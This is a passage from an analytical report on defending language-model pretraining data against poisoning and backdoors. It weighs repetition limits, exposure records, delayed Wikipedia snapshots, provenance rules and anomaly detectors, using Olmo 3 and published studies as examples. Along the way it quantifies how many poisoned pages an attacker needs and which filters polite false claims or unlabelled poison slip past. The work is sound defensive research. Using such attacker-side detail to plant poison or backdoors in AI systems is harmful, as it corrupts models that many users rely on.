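A lower limit therefore hurts only attackers who can get their pages near the top, and it helps those whose pages rank in the middle. One hundred poisoned pages between the 40% and 70% marks would have less than one exposure in total under a limit of seven, but 92 under a limit of one.

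Suppose an attacker whose documents are in the top band needs 250 exposures, and each repeat has its full effect. A limit of four raises the number of documents needed from 36 to 63, and a limit of one raises it to about 270. The limit of four is a weak obstacle, since someone who can write 36 pages that rank in the top 5% can probably write 63.

Limiting the named sources in Olmo 3 to four passes would affect only FineMath. Cutting it from 4.5 passes to four would remove 16 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the run. A limit of one pass would remove about 419 billion tokens, or 7%. Code would fall from 6.9% of the mixture to 2.3% and FineMath from 2.6% to 0.6%, and Ai2 would have to replace the lost tokens with new code and mathematics or with text that it had found less useful.

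Removing repeats from web text can also make a model worse. *Olmo 3* gives the example of choosing 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. Plain filtering would take the top quarter once, but Ai2 got better results with several copies of the top 5% and single copies of other pages. If it used the top 5% three times, the extra copies would replace the weakest two fifths of that quarter. Limiting each page to one copy would roughly mean using topic weights without the curve that gives better pages more copies. In Ai2's tests, that made scores about 11% worse for code and up to 3% worse for the other tasks.

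It is harder to estimate how much a limit of four passes over web text would harm the model. Chen and colleagues cite the finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over the same text do almost no harm compared with training on new text of the same quality. But a developer who lowers the limit from seven to four replaces the last three passes over a very good page with first passes over weaker pages, so the harm depends on how much weaker those pages are.

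A limit also has to apply to each document's total exposures across all pools, not just within each pool. If a mathematical page is in both FineMath and the crawl, a limit of four exposures per pool still allows eight. Developers can enforce the total limit only if they look for copies across pools.

### Inspecting the most repeated text first

Developers could keep an *exposure record*, which lists how many times the run will use each document, added up over every pool that contains it. They could then inspect the documents with the highest totals first. Most of the record is easy to compute because developers already set a repetition factor for each source and quality band, but matching copies and rewrites takes more work.

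If a band holds 5% of a topic's pool and is repeated seven times, it supplies training tokens equal to 0.05 × 7 = 35% of the pool. If the topic's average repetition factor is 0.55, inspecting this band would cover 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 64% of the topic's training tokens, whereas a random check of the same size would cover 5%.

Across the whole crawl, the top bands contain about 480 million pages and 400 billion tokens. The table estimates the compute needed to check them, based on MiniCPM4's figure of 6,000 GPU hours for a classifier based on a language model to process 15 trillion tokens. It compares this estimate with the roughly 980,000 GPU hours Ai2 needed for the main pretraining stage of its 32-billion-parameter model.

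| Check | Top bands only | Whole crawl pool |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on a language model | 160 GPU hours (0.02% of pretraining) | 3,300 GPU hours (0.3%) |
| A check 100 times as expensive | 16,000 GPU hours (1.7%) | 330,000 GPU hours (33%) |

If a classifier takes little compute, a developer has little reason to run it only on the top bands. The order in which bands are checked matters for compute-heavy checks, such as having a large model read each page closely, which a developer might run on 5% of the crawl but not on all of it.

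People reading a random sample would almost certainly miss the poison, because only 36 of the 480 million pages are poisoned, or about one in 13 million. Counting exposures by website or account might work better, because 36 pages with the same owner would add up to 252 exposures. But large legitimate sites would have far higher totals, so the count would help only when combined with another warning sign.

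Inspection by exposure is weakest against an attacker who doesn't rely on repeats. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used had one exposure each, so they would rank near the bottom of the list. No developer appears to have published an exposure record, but Ai2 has released its pools and final mixture, so outsiders could compile one for Olmo 3.

### Giving Wikipedia's editors more time

A bad edit can be repeated only if it is in the snapshot. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to how the Wikimedia Foundation makes its snapshots.

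The first defense is to copy articles in random order. An attacker could not predict when the Foundation would copy a particular article, so they would have to keep a bad edit in place for the whole process. The researchers estimate that volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit, and that a random order spread over 24 hours would therefore protect 89.5% of articles. The snapshot would be hardly any less fresh, because copying English Wikipedia already took nearly a day.

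That leaves 10.5% of articles unprotected. This figure can't be compared with the 6.5% success rate that the same researchers estimated without the defence, because the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious lower bound, while the 10.5% depends on an average that a minority of long-lasting edits pushes up. The two figures therefore don't show how much a random order would help. A random order would do nothing about the 10% of bad edits that last more than a day.

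The second proposal is a waiting period. The Foundation would copy the articles, wait, apply corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. Accepting changes only from trusted editors would keep an attacker from using the wait to remove good text. The researchers estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%.

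A day's delay matters little for training data. Ai2's copy of Wikipedia was more than two and a half years old when it published Olmo 3. A developer with such an old copy could also create its own waiting period by checking Wikipedia's public, timestamped list of edits. If volunteers later undid the version of an article in the snapshot, the developer could replace or drop the article. After two years, volunteers will have undone most of the bad edits they will ever notice. The steps that *Olmo 3* describes for Wikipedia do not include such a check.

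Neither proposal helps with false statements that nobody notices. Carlini and colleagues also expect less protection for articles with little activity and for languages with few moderators, where corrections take longer.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. It is unclear whether the Foundation adopted either proposal or whether its 2026 export still copies articles in a predictable order.

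Makers of image datasets have responded to a related risk, that a web address may later lead to a different image. By the time the paper appeared, six datasets, including Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M, had published a hash for each image, which is a code calculated from its contents. The researchers also added an option to a popular download tool to verify the hashes. Strict checks can discard a lot of harmless data. Of the 2.9 million Conceptual Captions images still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the original download. Checking hashes also can't detect images that were already poisoned when the dataset was made.

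### Deciding repetition by provenance

Developers could limit how often a page is repeated based on its origin as well as its quality score. For example, they could use a page that accepts anonymous comments or edits at most once, however high it scores. Graf and colleagues similarly suggest flagging pages with open comment forms or giving them less weight. They also suggest extracting comments separately and filtering them by their own rules. They did not test these suggestions. No published recipe appears to set repetition by how open a page is to public contributions.

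The rule would probably remove little training data. If comments are as common in the top band as in the whole crawl (3.4% of pages), using the band's pages with comments once instead of seven times would remove about 2% of the topic's tokens. A poisoned comment on one of those pages would then appear once in training instead of seven times. Removing all comments would protect more but would also remove useful discussion. One of the sets of good examples for Ai2's quality classifier came from a Reddit forum, so the developer may especially want this kind of text.

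Graf and colleagues also propose comparing captures of the same page over time and treating new comments as riskier. A developer could go further and repeat only text that appears in two captures several months apart. New pages would be used only once until the crawler returned. But surviving for several months is weaker evidence that text is reliable on the web than on Wikipedia, because many sites have nobody checking for false statements.

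A strict version of the rule would also limit Wikipedia to one pass. This wouldn't affect Olmo 3's main run, which averages 0.68 passes over Wikipedia, but it would have cut the number of Wikipedia tokens in GPT-3's training by more than two thirds. Languages with little good text outside Wikipedia would lose the most.

The rule does not stop attackers who own a website or a code repository, and these attackers can most easily reach the heavily repeated sources in Olmo 3. For such pages, a developer would need other evidence of trustworthiness. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many different sites. Deduplication removes this evidence, so the developer would have to count the copies before deleting them. A group that controls many sites could still pass this test.

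Changes to website software could also reduce poisoning. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages on which Graf and colleagues found comments. If more WordPress sites required an account to comment, limited how fast visitors could post, or flagged repetitive comments, fewer poisoned pages would enter the crawl. Unlike a repetition limit, this would protect every model trained on it.

### Why trusted sources get weaker filtering

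A good reputation can lead developers to repeat a source more and check it less. Zhang and colleagues note that OLMo's developers exempted Wikipedia from their toxicity filter. Such an exemption raises a poisoned document's chance of survival, s, in a source that may also have a high repetition factor, R.

Developers have a sensible reason for the exemption. Toxicity filters flag offensive words and subjects, but an encyclopedia should cover slurs, massacres and sexual violence. Zhang and colleagues note that rule-based filters can also remove text about the experiences of marginalised people. If volunteers have already reviewed the text, a filter may seem likely to delete more good articles than bad ones.

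But volunteers may not have reviewed the version in the snapshot. The check also takes too little computing time to justify skipping it. At MiniCPM4's rate, a classifier based on a language model could process Olmo 3's whole Wikipedia pool in about an hour and a half on one GPU.

A developer could avoid most of the harm from false alarms by comparing each flagged article with earlier and later versions, and keeping it if the flagged passage has been there for years. Filtering this way would catch some vandalism and some of the unsafe answers used in jailbreak attacks. Ending the exemption would do little against belief manipulation, because a toxicity filter wouldn't normally flag a polite false claim or a preference for one brand.

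### Detecting poison and backdoors

Filters that look for unusual text may also miss poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues expect perplexity filters to catch some gibberish, but they think false beliefs written in normal English would pass most filters.

A recent test on a curated dataset supports this. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, which looked normal, with 5,040 ordinary ones from a set of mathematics problems and answers. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and both together, and had each flag the most unusual 2% of examples. Most combinations found no poison. The best missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding every poisoned example without a false alarm.

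The test used fine-tuning data, about 2% of which was poisoned. Poison would be far rarer in pretraining data, so nearly every flagged page would be a false alarm. A developer might still use a weak detector to decide which pages not to repeat. If it flagged 2% of the top band and the developer used those pages once instead of seven times, the topic would lose only about 1% of its tokens. If the detector caught 38% of the poisoned pages, the average poisoned page would be used 4.7 times instead of seven, which is still more than a limit of four would allow.

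Filtering out text formatted as a chat would catch some crude poison. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, poison without chat labels shifted preferences by 18.2 percentage points, almost as much as the 19.0 points for poison written as a labelled conversation. After instruction tuning, the labelled poison still shifted preferences by 2.6 points, while the unlabelled poison had no measurable effect. Removing chat labels might therefore help the instruction-tuned model, even if it does little for the pretrained one.

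Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have one advantage, which is that the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the developer can then adapt its checks to the data and the trained model. They leave data filtering and the detection of backdoors in trained models to future work. If poison is found only after training, removing it completely may mean training again, which can be expensive. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days. An exposure record would at least show how often the model was trained on the documents in question.

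Developers could also test their defences with poison of their own. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in large training runs to learn when attacks work and whether detection methods find them. The same approach could measure the effect of repetition. A developer could plant three backdoors with 252 exposures each, the first using 252 documents once, the second using 63 documents four times, and the third using 36 documents seven times. Each would need its own trigger and a behaviour of similar difficulty, so that learning one did not help with the others. If the third backdoor worked as well as the first, limiting repeats would be a useful defence. If the third failed, developers could repeat good pages with less concern about backdoors of that kind.
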